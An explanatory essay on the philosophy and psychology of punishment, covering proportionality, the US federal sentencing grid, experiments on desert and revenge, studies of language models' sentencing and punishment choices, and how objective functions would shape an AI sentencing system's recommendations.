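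Some critics conclude that proportionality is an illusion. Kershnar, a philosopher, argues that no adequate equation connects the significance of a wrong with the amount of punishment, partly because the two share no metric, and that without an equation there is no proportionality. He seems right that there is no equation, but it doesn't follow that there is no proportionality. Anyone can see that a coat is much too big for a child without using a formula. Greg Roebuck and David Wood put the burden of proof on whoever punishes. They argue that nobody can show that a given sentence is not too large, so retributivists ought to abolish punishment. They assume that an exact deserved amount exists and that a court may unknowingly exceed it. If desert only marks out an acceptable range, a sentence within that range is not too large.

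Uncertainty is still a reason to stay near the bottom of the range. So is the principle of parsimony, which holds that because punishment involves suffering, a country should inflict as little as the vague limits of desert and its other goals allow. (Parsimony differs from mercy because it lowers the whole scale, whereas mercy gives one wrongdoer less than he deserves.) A country following this principle would choose the first list in the table over the second. Parsimony is a good reason for that choice, but it comes from concern about suffering, not from desert.

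### How heavy is a year in prison?

The penalty function needs a unit for punishment as well as for wrongdoing. Months in prison work for comparing prison sentences with each other, but not with fines or community service. Von Hirsch and Ashworth measure severity by how far a punishment sets back interests that people generally share, such as freedom of movement, choice of activities and companions, and privacy. Prison sets back all of these, while most fines leave them largely intact, so we can call prison the heavier punishment without asking how any particular prisoner feels.

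We still have to decide how much each interest counts. Whether two weeks in solitary confinement is worse than two months in an open prison depends on how much company matters compared with time. Husak, another philosopher, admits that he can't solve a problem about proportionality that most people think is one of the easier ones, and can only minimise its importance. He keeps the principle anyway because nearly all theorists of punishment, including consequentialists, accept it in some form. That is a reason to keep looking for a measure, but it gives judges little help in the meantime.

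Adam Kolber, a legal scholar and critic of retributivism, thinks that measuring interests leaves out how a punishment feels to the person punished. Suppose two men each break someone's jaw and get two years in prison. One is severely claustrophobic and spends his nights in terror, while the other has slept rough for years and finds prison restful. Kolber argues that the severity of a punishment depends at least partly on how bad it feels, so retributivists who ignore this are punishing disproportionately. But if they took it into account, they would have to give the frightened man a shorter sentence and the contented man a longer or harsher one. A few retributivists accept this and want to reform sentencing to reflect it, but most don't.

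Von Hirsch and Ashworth can say that both men lose the same liberty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this answer inadequate by itself, since hard treatment is supposed to be unpleasant. It relies instead on the requirement that the punisher intend the hardship. The court may foresee the claustrophobic man's extra terror, but it intends only two years of something most people would find hard.

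The extra terror still needs a justification. On this account, it is justified if the sentence itself is deserved, punishing is important enough to outweigh the terror, and preventing the terror would be too burdensome. Tailoring sentences to each prisoner's feelings would encourage people to fake distress, make penalties unpredictable and give officials a power they could abuse. Prisons should still help in extreme cases, for example by giving a heater to someone unusually sensitive to cold. These are convincing reasons not to measure suffering in court, but the claustrophobic man's punishment may still be heavier than the other man's.

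Kolber's later objection is harder to answer. Suppose the attacker spends six months in jail awaiting trial and then receives a two-year sentence. Countries that detain people before trial seem always to subtract the time served, and making him serve another full two years would seem unjust. Yet nobody intended those six months as punishment. If they count towards what he deserves, then unintended hardship counts, and we need a reason to exclude the claustrophobic man's.

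The credit seems to be owed, so a retributivist can't easily call it mercy, which is usually optional. Perhaps the best reply is to keep measuring punishment by interests and drop the appeal to intention. Six months in jail takes away the same liberty before a trial as after it, so the time before trial counts, while the claustrophobic man loses no more liberty than anyone else. The retributivist would then have to explain how a man can serve part of a punishment before anyone has decided to punish him.

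### Desert as a range

Under limiting retributivism, desert sets a range of punishments rather than an exact amount. According to Norval Morris, the criminologist most closely associated with the view, and later Richard Frase, we can make only very general statements about what a crime deserves, and consequentialist reasons should settle the rest. If breaking a jaw deserves between one and three years, a court may choose whichever sentence in that range does the most good. With the invented figures from the earlier utilitarian example, the court would choose two years. If other figures favoured ten years, it could impose no more than three.

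The main objection comes from ordinal proportionality, the principle that equally serious crimes deserve equally severe punishments. A court can stay within the range and still treat people unequally. Suppose it gives one man a year in prison and another three for exactly the same assault, because the second seems likely to hit somebody again. Both men deserve the same sentence, even if its exact length is uncertain. Von Hirsch, Ashworth and Robinson all argue that such comparisons leave courts much less freedom than the width of the range suggests.

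Morris's defenders can reply that equality is one consideration among several, and that preventing another broken jaw may outweigh it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that if the ranges for murder and robbery overlap, a judge could give a dangerous robber a longer sentence than a murderer who poses no danger. Someone who believes that worse wrongs deserve heavier penalties will find that difficult to accept.

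Negative retributivists use desert only to limit how severe a punishment may be, much as a cap would limit the penalties a computer system may recommend. Walker calls this approach "modern retributivism". English statutes long worked this way, setting a maximum sentence for the worst case and letting the judge decide the sentence within that limit. Historians could argue, though, that politics determined the maximums rather than any theory of desert.

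Walker adds that a ceiling on punishment could come from something other than desert. Bentham wanted punishment to be frugal, or cost-effective. The criminologist John Braithwaite and the philosopher Philip Pettit proposed lowering the maximum penalty for a crime until it became more common. Both proposals are hard to carry out, because the effects of punishment are much harder to estimate than its costs, and because crime rates don't closely follow the severity of penalties. So someone who gives up on desert because it doesn't yield a number will have trouble getting one from the alternatives too.

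### The federal grid

In 1984 the US Congress created a Sentencing Commission and told it to write guidelines that would reduce the differences between sentences for similar crimes. The guidelines, in force since November 1987, closely resemble a penalty function. The court starts from a base level for the offence and adjusts it for facts such as an injury or a weapon, to reach a level from 1 to 43. It then places the defendant in one of six categories according to his criminal record, and uses the level and category to look up a range of months in a grid.

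Suppose the blow that broke the neighbour's jaw were assigned offence level 15. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Table* (2025) gives 18 to 24 months for a man with little or no record and 41 to 51 months for a man in the highest criminal-history category. At level 21, the man with little or no record would face 37 to 46 months. The Commission designed the grid so that a rise of six levels roughly doubles a sentence from any starting point, or about 12 per cent per level. If it moved every offence up six levels, most sentences would roughly double and the ranking of offences would stay almost the same, except near the top, where the penalty is already life.

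The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Historical Introduction to the Guidelines Manual* (2025) reprints the first Commission's account of how it arrived at this system. The Commission first tried to base sentences on all the harm an offender had actually caused, but found no practical way to add the harms up. A man who injures ten people in a fight may deserve more punishment than one who injures one person, but not necessarily ten times more. Courts also treated a bruise from a bank robbery differently from a bruise from a breach of the peace. The Commission decided that one attempted solution, which involved quadratic roots, was too complex to work.

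Some people urged the Commission to base punishment mainly on "just deserts", meaning the offender's culpability and the harm he caused, and others urged it to base punishment on crime control. The Commission declined to choose, saying that the two philosophies would give the same or similar results in most cases.

The six columns for criminal record give reason to doubt this. A supporter of crime control has an obvious reason to give longer sentences to people who keep offending. Many retributivists object that someone who has served his sentence for one crime should not be punished for it again when he commits another. Others think that first offenders deserve a discount for human frailty, and that the discount should shrink each time they reoffend, or that a repeat offender is also to blame for failing to organise his life to stay out of trouble. But at level 15 the worst record more than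 doubles the sentence, and human frailty would hardly justify a discount that large.

Instead of a theory, the Commission used past sentences as its starting point. It analysed summary reports of some 40,000 convictions and a sample of 10,000 more detailed presentence reports, to estimate how long people had served and which facts had made a difference. Its argument was that believers in desert can't say exactly what a crime deserves, and believers in crime control lack the data to say exactly what would prevent it, so both might accept the distinctions that judges and legislators had drawn over time. (A system trained to imitate past sentences relies on much the same argument.)

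This is a reasonable way to start, but the Commission did not follow it completely. Congress had imposed longer sentences for drug crimes. The Commission itself concluded that courts had been more lenient with economic crimes such as fraud, tax evasion and embezzlement than with other behaviour that seemed equivalent, and had given too many of these offenders probation. It wrote in at least short prison terms, which it said would deter. The Commission needed some standard besides past sentencing to judge that courts had treated equivalent crimes differently. By giving deterrence as a reason for prison, it also relied on one of the two philosophies it had declined to choose between.

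The guidelines were binding until *United States v. Booker* (2005). The Supreme Court held that a judge could not use them to increase a sentence because of facts, other than a previous conviction, that no jury had found and the defendant had not admitted. It therefore made them advisory. Under the manual dated 1 November 2025, described in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Introduction, Authority, and General Application Principles* (2025), a court first calculates the range and then considers the other factors in the sentencing statute. The sentence must be "sufficient, but not greater than necessary" for just punishment, deterrence, protection of the public and rehabilitation. The manual doesn't rank these purposes, so a judge who thinks the range is less than the attacker deserves but enough to deter him must still decide which purpose matters more. The Commission has removed the manual's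 list of grounds for departing from the range, though judges may still go outside the range for the same reasons.

The range still matters a good deal. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Sentencing Process* (2026) calls the guidelines the starting point and anchor for every federal sentence, and counts 61,678 defendants sentenced under them in fiscal year 2024. Their interpretation is also still disputed. *What's At Stake As Justices Rethink Sentencing Commentary* (Ghose, O'Connell and Eriksen, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court heard a case on 13 October 2026 about whether courts must still defer to the Commission's commentary on its own rules.

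The Commission sent Congress further changes in April 2026, due to take effect on 1 November unless Congress intervenes. One deletes 26 of the 298 offence characteristics that can alter a sentence, because courts had not applied any of the 26 in five years, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026). Another adjusts the table that converts the money lost in a crime into offence levels. In *The Inflation Adjustment* (2026), the law firm Steptoe describes this as the table's first inflation adjustment in over a decade and expects it to reduce the sentences that many defendants in financial cases face. Between adjustments, rising prices could move a fraud of the same real value up the table and lengthen the recommended sentence, although nobody had decided that fraudsters deserved more punishment.

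## What do people and language models do when they punish?

The judges whose past sentences guided the US Sentencing Commission had motives of their own, and psychologists have tried to find out what people in general want when they punish. Asking them is not enough, because people tend to agree with every reason for punishment on a list and may not know which one influenced their decision (Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson, *Why Do We Punish?*, 2002). So most experimenters change one fact about a wrong and see whether the punishment changes too.

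### Desert or deterrence?

In their main experiment, Carlsmith and colleagues gave each of 336 Princeton students a short story about a deliberate crime and asked how severely to punish it. The stories differed in ways that a retributivist should care about. Some students read about a man who embezzled from his employer, and others about a man who illegally dumped toxic waste to raise his profits. In another version of the experiment, the crime was always embezzlement, but the man either sent the money to his company's underpaid factory workers overseas or spent it on luxuries and gambling debts.

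The stories also varied in ways that matter to someone who punishes to deter, such as how hard the crime was to detect. Suppose a fraud brings in $10,000 and the only thing a swindler fears is a fine. To make fraud unprofitable, we need

chance of being caught × fine ≥ $10,000

If a $20,000 fine is enough to deter swindlers when the police catch half of them, the fine has to be $100,000 when the police catch one in ten. But the lower catch rate doesn't mean that a swindler deserves more punishment. In a third version, the experimenters varied how much publicity the sentence would get, since a punishment deters other people only if they hear about it.

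The students' average ratings, on a scale of severity from 1 to 7, were as follows.

| | Milder crime or better motive | Worse crime or worse motive |
|---|---|---|
| Less need for deterrence | 4.09 | 5.34 |
| More need for deterrence | 4.17 | 5.46 |

A worse crime or motive added about 1.3 points, which meant going from several months in prison to slightly over a year. A greater need for deterrence added about 0.1 points, which could be due to chance.

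In a preliminary survey of 117 students, 68 per cent saw the connection between detection and deterrence, so some students may have missed it. But even those who endorsed sentencing by difficulty of detection and rejected sentencing by desert responded only slightly to the deterrence facts. In a later experiment with 351 people, participants said they strongly preferred deterrence as a theory, then gave sentences that seemed to depend on desert alone.

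The gap between what Princeton students say and what they do also appears in the wider population. In *On Justifying Punishment*, Carlsmith (2008) used nationally representative samples and found that people supported laws based on deterrence in the abstract but rejected what those laws implied. As he told Science News, in *Why people punish*, "people don't seem to know why they punish." In earlier research on the death penalty, supporters often said it deterred murder, but they didn't change their minds when researchers gave them evidence that it did not.

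People also seem to give little weight to incapacitation. *Incapacitation and Just Deserts as Motives for Punishment* (Darley, Carlsmith and Robinson, 2000) varied how serious an offence was and how likely the offender was to commit another. Participants gave longer sentences for more serious offences but not for offenders who were more likely to reoffend. The main exception was a man whose violence came from a brain tumour. He was hardly to blame for it, so participants had little basis for sentencing him according to what he deserved. The first of the two experiments had only 54 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, the result differs greatly from the federal grid, which gives repeat offenders longer sentences.

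These experiments are better evidence against deterrence as a motive than for desert. Detection and publicity, which matter for deterrence, made almost no difference to the sentences. Longer sentences for dumping toxic waste than for embezzlement don't show that the motive was desert, because a consequentialist could also give them to prevent the greater harm.

Desert is also hard to separate from anger here. Carlsmith and colleagues asked the students how serious they thought the crime was and how morally outraged they felt. Once the experimenters controlled for those two answers, the story a student had read no longer helped to predict the punishment (the coefficient linking them fell from 0.48 to −0.01). A student who calmly judged that the polluter deserved a year and one who was only furious with him would look the same in these results. On Barton's definition, neither is taking revenge,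 since neither has a personal tie to the victims. But if revenge requires only resentment of an injury to somebody, as Rosebury thinks, the experiment can't rule out a vengeful motive.

### Does revenge make people feel better?

Nozick listed pleasure in another's suffering as one of the features of revenge, and Levy thinks hurting an offender brings relief. Carlsmith, Wilson and Gilbert (2008) tested this in *The Paradoxical Consequences of Revenge* by cheating people and letting some of them retaliate.

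Forty-eight students each played an investment game with three computer programs that they believed were people. Everyone began with a dollar. Any money put into a common pot grew by 40 per cent, and all four players then shared it equally, including anyone who had put in nothing. A player therefore got back only 35 cents for each dollar she invested, and did best by keeping her money while the others invested theirs. One of the programmed players sent everyone a message urging cooperation, then stopped cooperating itself. By the end it had earned $5.59, while the students had earned $2.51 on average.

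A third of the students could then fine other players anonymously. Each 5 cents they spent took 15 cents from the person they fined. Another third never heard about fines, and the rest imagined fining someone and predicted how they would feel. After the experimenters excluded three students who were free riders themselves, each group had 15 members. Fourteen of the 15 who could fine others did so, spending an average of 51 cents to take $1.53 from the cheat.

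Students who had the chance to punish the cheat ended up in a worse mood than those who did not, averaging 3.52 against 4.79 on a 7-point scale. Students who only imagined punishing her predicted 4.53. Ten minutes later, the punishers were also thinking about her more than the others were, with an average of 4.33 against 2.67. Yet every punisher said they would have felt worse if they had not been allowed to punish her.

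Carlsmith, Wilson and Gilbert think that punishing someone keeps the offence in mind, while people who can't punish may decide that it was trivial and move on. In another experiment, with 75 students, some learned that a different player had fined the cheat. Their average mood was 4.33, compared with 3.74 for those who could fine her themselves and 4.58 for those who never heard of fines. So learning that someone else had punished her didn't clearly worsen the students' mood, but it didn't improve it either. The neighbour with the broken jaw may be disappointed if he expects to enjoy seeing his attacker sentenced.

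I would not rely heavily on this result. The groups were tiny, the students had lost only a couple of dollars to a stranger, and nobody asked how they felt a month later. The mood score also counted feeling "vengeful" as a bad mood, and that item had the largest gap between the groups, 2.07 points. This might mean only that offering people revenge makes them feel vengeful, although the punishers were also more irritated. And because almost everyone who could punish did, we can't tell whether the fine or just the offer worsened their mood.

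The experiment helps refine Nozick's list. If revenge had to bring pleasure, most of these students would not count as having taken revenge, which seems wrong. They did expect it to make them feel better, so a definition that required only the hope of satisfaction would fit them more closely, though it would still leave out Rosebury's bereaved parent.

### Being understood, and punishing in secret

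The cheat in these games never replied, which may be partly why fining her was so unsatisfying. In *What Gives Victims Satisfaction When They Seek Revenge?* (2011), Gollwitzer, Meder and Schmitt tested whether avengers want the offender to suffer as they did, or to understand that he is suffering because of what he did. People who had taken revenge on an unfair partner were more satisfied when his reply showed that he understood the reason than when it didn't, though he lost the same amount either way.

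This fits Duff's idea that punishment communicates censure, but it doesn't make the avengers retributivists, since Nozick attributed the same wish to both avengers and punishers. The victims may also have been pleased by such a reply for a practical reason, since someone who sees that he was unfair is less likely to be unfair again. Or they may have enjoyed hearing that they were right.

In some rounds of the game in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* (Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr, 2014), people could pay to reduce the earnings of someone who had behaved selfishly, knowing that he would never find out. Such a punishment can't teach him anything or deter anyone else. Victims often paid for it anyway, and so did observers who had lost nothing.

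I find this the clearest evidence that people will punish without expecting any good to come of it. It also shows that wanting to be understood is not their only motive, because nobody here could hope to be. Two other explanations remain possible. People may dislike seeing a selfish player end up richer than everyone else and want to even out the earnings, regardless of what he deserves. Or they may be following a habit from ordinary life, where offenders usually find out who punished them and why.

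The experiment doesn't show whether the motive was retribution or revenge, and experimenters often don't try to distinguish them. *Examining Consequentialist Punishment Motives in One-Shot Social Dilemmas*, for instance, explains retribution in such games as "an act of revenge". The observers had no personal tie to the victim, so if revenge requires such a tie, they were punishing a wrong without taking revenge. The victims who made the same choice may have had either motive.

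### Language models in a punishment game

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to continue text by training on enormous quantities of human writing. Researchers have had them play some of the same games. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) used third-party punishment, in which the punisher is someone the wrong did not harm.

In each round, one player divided 30 points with another, who had to accept. The divider kept between 15 and 20 points. An observer with 10 points of his own then decided whether to punish the divider. Punishing took away all the divider's points and between 0 and 9 of the observer's, depending on the round. There were 60 rounds, one for each combination of six splits and ten amounts the observer could lose. After seeing the split, and again after deciding, the observer rated how pleasant and how intense his feelings were,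 each on a scale from −100 to +100.

The researchers compared 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults with four models: GPT-3.5 and o3-mini from OpenAI, and V3 and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. o3-mini and R1 are reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer. The researchers ran each model 1,017 times, each time having it play one of the human participants based on a description that included age, sex and scores on questionnaires about traits such as sensitivity to injustice. Without these descriptions, the models' answers looked less human.

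All four models punished more than people did. The odds that o3-mini would punish were about 12 times a person's odds, and R1's were about 45 times. If a person punished half the time (odds of 1 to 1), a model with 12 times those odds would punish about 92 per cent of the time.

People punished more often as the split became more unfair. The models' punishment rates instead jumped as soon as the divider kept 16 points and gave away 14, and then stayed high. Taking all 16 points from a divider who kept one more than half looks disproportionate, but the game offers no smaller penalty. An observer who thinks slight greed deserves a slight punishment must choose between far too much and none, and most people would probably choose not to punish. We can't tell from this game what the models would have done with a choice of penalties.

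Cost also influenced the models' decisions less than people's. Liu and colleagues trained a separate program to predict each decision from the unfairness of the split, the cost of punishing, and the two ratings of emotion, and estimated how much each factor contributed to its predictions. For people, unfairness contributed 34 per cent, cost 31 per cent and the pleasantness of their feelings 21 per cent. For o3-mini and R1, pleasantness contributed 43 and 41 per cent. Cost contributed between 11 and 28 per cent across the four models, and GPT-3.5 punished more when punishing cost more.

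People took the cost of punishing into account even though they had little at stake. A point was worth a hundredth of a yuan, so the most anyone could lose in a round was 0.09 yuan. So the difference is probably not just because the models had nothing to spend their points on. The models may have learned from human writing that unfairness should be punished without learning how readily people drop that principle when it costs them something. All four models were released by May 2025, which makes them fairly old for the field. The two reasoning models were more sensitive to cost than the other two.

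### Angry words and punitive choices

The title *Outraged AI* suggests that the models punished because they were angry, and three of the four did tend to punish more when they reported worse feelings. With cost held constant, the correlation between unpleasant feelings and punishment was 0.73 for o3-mini, 0.62 for R1 and 0.44 for V3, compared with 0.19 for people. For GPT-3.5 it was only 0.10, and the model reported negative feelings even about perfectly fair splits, so its reported feelings are a poor guide to why it punished far more than people did.

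Liu and colleagues tried to show that emotion was a cause of punishment by running the game again without asking about feelings. Both models and people punished less. The researchers conclude that the models' decisions may come from an intermediate emotional state and that the result can't be just a pattern inherited from training text.

I don't think this follows. A language model generates each word based on the preceding words. If it has just written that a split makes it feel −80, "punish" is a more natural continuation than "accept", because in human writing, people who say they are outraged usually act on it. A model that had only learned this pattern would also punish more when asked about its feelings. GPT-3.5's results also fit the emotional explanation poorly. Asking about its feelings raised its punishment rate more than any other model's, but its answers barely predicted what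 it did.

A better comparison would ask the model to report something other than its feelings in the same format. In the study, 142 people either rated their feelings on a grid or marked the answer to a sum on an identical one. People punished more after rating their feelings, though the effect was small. As reported, this comparison did not include models, so some of the models' increase may come from being asked for a report of any kind.

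Emotional material does not always sway models. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied whether the defendant came across as sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, the reverse of the result for the judges. An appeal is a different task from a points game, and a model trained on many judgments may well have learned that appeal courts are supposed to discuss precedent.

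For anyone worried about vengeful AI, the penalty a model chooses matters more than its tone. A model could mildly recommend ten years in prison for a broken jaw, or denounce the attacker at length and recommend only one year. Similarly, even if the observers in the points game sounded outraged, they had no stake in how the points were split and no personal tie to the player who lost out.

### What changes a model's sentence?

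Researchers who study sentencing directly have used much the same method as the psychologists, changing one fact and comparing the results. The largest such test is *LLMs on Trial* (2025), by Hu, Xue and colleagues. They took 1,100 Chinese court documents and altered details that should make no legal difference, such as the defendant's sex, the judge's age, or whether the court had broadcast the trial online. They left out combinations where the detail could matter in law, such as a defendant's occupation in a bribery case. They gave 16 models the resulting 177,100 versions of the facts, which covered 65 kinds of detail.

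They measured unfairness in three ways. Inconsistency is how often the sentence changes when an irrelevant detail changes. If *p* is the proportion of cases in which changing a given detail alters the sentence, and *w* is the weight given to that detail according to how many cases it appears in, then

inconsistency = sum of (*w* × *p*) / sum of *w*

A model is biased if changing a detail such as the offender's sex shifts its sentences in a consistent direction. Suppose we replace the man who broke his neighbour's jaw with a woman, and do the same in a hundred similar cases. If the sentence goes up by two months in half of them and down by two months in the other half, the model is inconsistent but not biased. If the women get two months less every time, the model is both inconsistent and biased.

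A model has imbalanced inaccuracy when its predictions differ from real court sentences by more for one group than for another. In an example from Hu and colleagues, the real sentence is 150 months for both men and women, but the model predicts 100 months for men and 200 for women. These predictions are plainly biased, but the inaccuracy is balanced because both errors are 50 months.

They found all three problems across the models. Bias was strongest for demographic details. Larger and newer models were not significantly fairer, and a model's country of origin made no significant difference.

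Models that were more inconsistent tended to be less biased, and models that more accurately predicted the sentences Chinese judges actually gave tended to be more biased. If those judges were influenced by things that should not have mattered, a model could become more accurate by learning the same habits, which I suspect explains the second finding. The correlation doesn't prove this, but it is a good reason not to treat this kind of accuracy as a measure of justice.

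The direction of a bias can also be hard to guess. *Is Artificial Intelligence Fair for All?* reports 3,236 sentencing recommendations from six models, which on average gave heterosexual defendants longer sentences than LGBTQ defendants. Someone who checked only for harsher treatment of LGBTQ defendants would have missed this gap. It occurred mostly in cases where the context made sexual orientation prominent, and changing the instructions reduced it but did not remove it.

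### Consistent sentences

Human sentencing is inconsistent. The University of Cambridge describes a doctoral student's study in which many people chose a sentence for the same theft. About 54 per cent chose a suspended prison sentence, 30 per cent community service, 9 per cent immediate prison and 5 per cent a fine. Those who agreed on prison still differed by years over its length. Robinson and Kurzban found that people agree about which crimes are worse, but that agreement evidently doesn't extend to how those crimes should be punished.

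Language models might sentence better than judges. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (Gazal-Ayal, Elyoseph and Solomon, 2026) gave two invented cases, one of rape and one of violence, to 123 retired judges and to versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges'. They were also closer to the judges' average than individual judges' sentences were, which the paper describes as greater accuracy.

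They admit that nobody knows the correct sentence and call the judges' average a conservative benchmark. They argue that a model that does better by this standard is closer to any plausible correct answer, but it can be further from one. Suppose three judges give the man who broke his neighbour's jaw one, two and six years, and a model always gives him four. The judges' average is three years. The model misses it by one year and the judges miss it by two on average, so the model counts as more accurate. But if the right sentence is one year, as one of the judges thought, the model is wrong by three years and the judges by an average of only two.

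The comparison also favours the model, because judges who disagree with one another must differ from their own average, while a system that always gives a middling sentence will be close to that average even if it ignores the facts of the case. And two cases can't show whether a model responds properly to the differences between one broken jaw and another. A system that gave every violent offender the same term would show no disparity, even though it ignored those differences.

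*Comparing AI and Human judges*, a pilot study from the same university, compared models' sentences with real ones and found a strong correlation. It also found agreement between models and between repeated runs of the same model. These results are better evidence that models can tell serious cases from minor ones than that they set the same amounts of punishment as courts. If a model gave five times the court's sentence in every case, the correlation would still be perfect, just as multiplying the list of penalties by five preserved the ranking of crimes.

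But models are often inconsistent on hard legal questions. The Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?* cites work by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, who found that the same model, given the same facts and law, often reached different conclusions on such questions. Sentencing for a fairly typical assault may be easier to repeat, because a model can give a customary sentence without resolving a difficult point of law.

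Judging consistently can also mean repeating the same mistake. In NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors*, models acting as jurors in sexual assault cases varied less than human jurors and needed more convincing to convict, but they showed the same psychological biases. Twelve jurors with different prejudices may notice and correct one another's, which 12 copies of one model would be much less likely to do.

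The models in the points game were harsher than people, but this doesn't seem to be a general trait. *Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making* compared recommendations from Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini with judges' decisions in 150 parole cases. The models agreed with the judges in 56 to 68 per cent of cases and leaned towards rehabilitation. The study calls this a bias, and it is one relative to the judges' decisions. But someone who thinks parole is meant to reform prisoners could argue from the same figures that the judges were biased towards punishment.

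## What happens when a punishment system is given an objective?

The parole study used judges' decisions as its standard, and anyone who builds a system to recommend punishments has to choose a standard too. That choice can change a sentence by years even if the system meets its standard perfectly.

Developers could give a system a consequentialist aim, such as reducing reoffending by the person it sentences or deterring other people. A retributivist would prefer it to follow a schedule of what each offence deserves. Developers who don't want to take sides might train it to imitate past sentences, an approach roughly like the US Sentencing Commission's. Or they could have it satisfy the public or victims, such as the neighbour who wants ten years for his broken jaw.

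### Two offenders

Suppose a court has two people to sentence. A woman of seventy poisoned her husband for his pension. She is frail and will almost certainly never harm anyone again. A man of twenty-two broke into an empty house and stole a television to pay for drugs, and he will almost certainly do it again. The table gives the sentence that a system would choose if it had only one objective. (The figures are invented. The deserved sentences are those in the first list of penalties used earlier to illustrate proportionality.)

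| Only objective | The poisoner | The burglar |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce reoffending | No prison | 6 years |
| Deter others | 8 years | 4 years |
| Imitate past sentences | 17 years | 1½ years |
| Follow a desert schedule | 15 years | 6 months |
| Satisfy victims or the public | The legal maximum | The legal maximum |

Prison would prevent no further crimes by the poisoner, and we assume the burglar will grow out of burglary by twenty-eight. For the deterrent sentences, we assume the police solve most murders but few burglaries, so deterring burglars takes a heavier threat than their crime alone would suggest. For the last row, we assume each extra year in prison pleases the victims a little more.

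Most courts would want some mixture of these. If *s* is the sentence in years, a simple scoring formula with one term for each objective is

score = −*a*(*s* − *r*)² − *b*(*s* − *d*)² − *c*(*s* − *p*)² − *e*(*s* − *j*)² + *vs*

Here *r*, *d*, *p* and *j* are the sentences that would best reduce reoffending, deter others, match past practice and give the offender what he deserves. The weights *a*, *b*, *c* and *e* set how much each of these matters. Each squared term is zero when *s* hits its target and falls further below zero as *s* moves away. The last term adds *v* points of satisfaction for every year. The system picks the sentence with the highest score, which is

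*s* = (*ar* + *bd* + *cp* + *ej* + *v*/2) / (*a* + *b* + *c* + *e*)

If we ignore the victims for now (*v* = 0) and set the other weights to 1, the poisoner gets ten years and the burglar three. That ranking looks sensible, but ten years is the wrong sentence for the poisoner on each of the four views. It is pointless if the aim is to stop her reoffending and too short if she deserves fifteen.

The ranking also depends on the weights. If the court cares more about reoffending and raises *a* to 10, the poisoner gets about three years and the burglar about five. The burglar's sentence becomes longer than hers once *a* passes roughly 5.7, so a system could break the rule that worse wrongs deserve heavier penalties even though desert is one of its objectives. Squaring the distances also affects the sentence. With plain distances and equal weights, any sentence from eight to fifteen years would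 score equally well for the poisoner. It is hard to think of a moral reason for preferring squares, yet that choice could add several years to her sentence.

### A reward for suffering

Now suppose the poisoner's stepchildren are furious, and the developers set *v* at 16. With the other weights back at 1, her sentence rises from ten years to twelve. If *v* is 160, it rises to thirty. No fact about the murder limits this increase. The other terms hold the sentence down, but they are an outside reason for stopping, like an avenger's fear of prison. Without them, the system would always choose the longest sentence the law allowed.

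Nozick treats the lack of an internal limit as one of the marks of revenge. The system can lack such a limit without feeling anything, because the formula doesn't contain one. The formula's last term also functions partly as pleasure does in an avenger, since it rises as the offender suffers and the system chooses sentences that increase it. This still isn't revenge on Barton's definition, because the system has no personal tie to the murdered man. But the poisoner would have much the same complaint about a thirty-year sentence whether it came from such a formula or from an angry stepson.

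A retributive system may also reward suffering. With a desert target of fifteen years, each added year raises the desert score up to that point and lowers it afterward. Developers could put a similar limit on the victims' satisfaction by replacing *vs* with *v* times the smaller of *s* and *j*. Years beyond what the poisoner deserved would then add nothing to the score for satisfaction.

One way to detect an uncapped reward for suffering is to offer the system the same benefits with less suffering. Suppose a new treatment would cure the burglar's addiction in a month and make him perfectly safe. A system designed only to reduce reoffending would release him after the treatment. A system following a desert schedule would hold him for six months. A system with a large enough *v* would hold him for as long as it could. If it also controlled prison conditions, it would take the heater away from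 a prisoner who was unusually sensitive to cold.

Developers could build in such a reward without meaning to. Suppose they show members of the public pairs of prison sentences for violent crimes and train the system to choose the one people prefer. If every sentence shown is between one and five years and most people choose the longer one, the system may learn that longer is better. The people who made those choices might have been appalled by a fifty-year sentence, but they were never shown one.

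### Deterrence by arithmetic

We can also write the condition for making fraud unprofitable as a minimum penalty:

penalty ≥ gain / chance of capture

If a theft brings in 1,000 and the police catch one thief in ten, the fine has to be at least 1,000 / 0.1 = 10,000.

This fine may well be more than the thief deserves. If a theft of 1,000 deserves a fine of 3,000 at most, he can complain that the other 7,000 has nothing to do with how bad his theft was, and that he is paying it because the police failed to catch nine other people.

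Under the formula, a court that fines no one more than 3,000 can deter thieves only if the police catch at least one in three. Taxpayers would then bear some of the cost of deterrence instead of the thief. If the police catch fewer, the court has to accept that some thefts will remain profitable.

The rule also leaves out the harm. A man who burns down a shop for an insurance payment of 1,000 and kills the family upstairs has gained as much as the thief, so if his chance of capture is the same, the rule requires the same minimum penalty. It is also unclear what the rule requires for the broken jaw, since the attacker gained nothing that a court could price. Developers could fix the arson case by using the victim's loss instead of the offender's gain, but dividing that loss by the chance of capture would still punish one offender for the crimes of others.

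Even as a prediction, the arithmetic is rough. It assumes that thieves know their chances of being caught, that they weigh an unlikely large fine the same as a certain small one, and that they can pay. A thief who has only 500 has no more to fear from a fine of 10,000 than from one of 500, unless the court can imprison him for not paying.

### Learning from past sentences

Developers could avoid setting targets and train a system to predict what judges would do. The system would then learn from everything that influenced the judges, including their anger. Suppose that

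past sentence = deserved part + vengeful part

and that judges have usually given two years for breaking a jaw. Perhaps all 24 months were deserved. Perhaps 18 were deserved and 6 came from anger, or 12 and 12. A system that imitates the judges perfectly recommends 24 months in each case.

More data of the same kind won't help. If a deserved part *D* and a vengeful part *V* fit every past sentence, then *D* + *g* and *V* − *g* fit them just as well, for any *g*, because

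(*D* + *g*) + (*V* − *g*) = *D* + *V*

We can recover the sum as exactly as we like and still know nothing about how to divide it.

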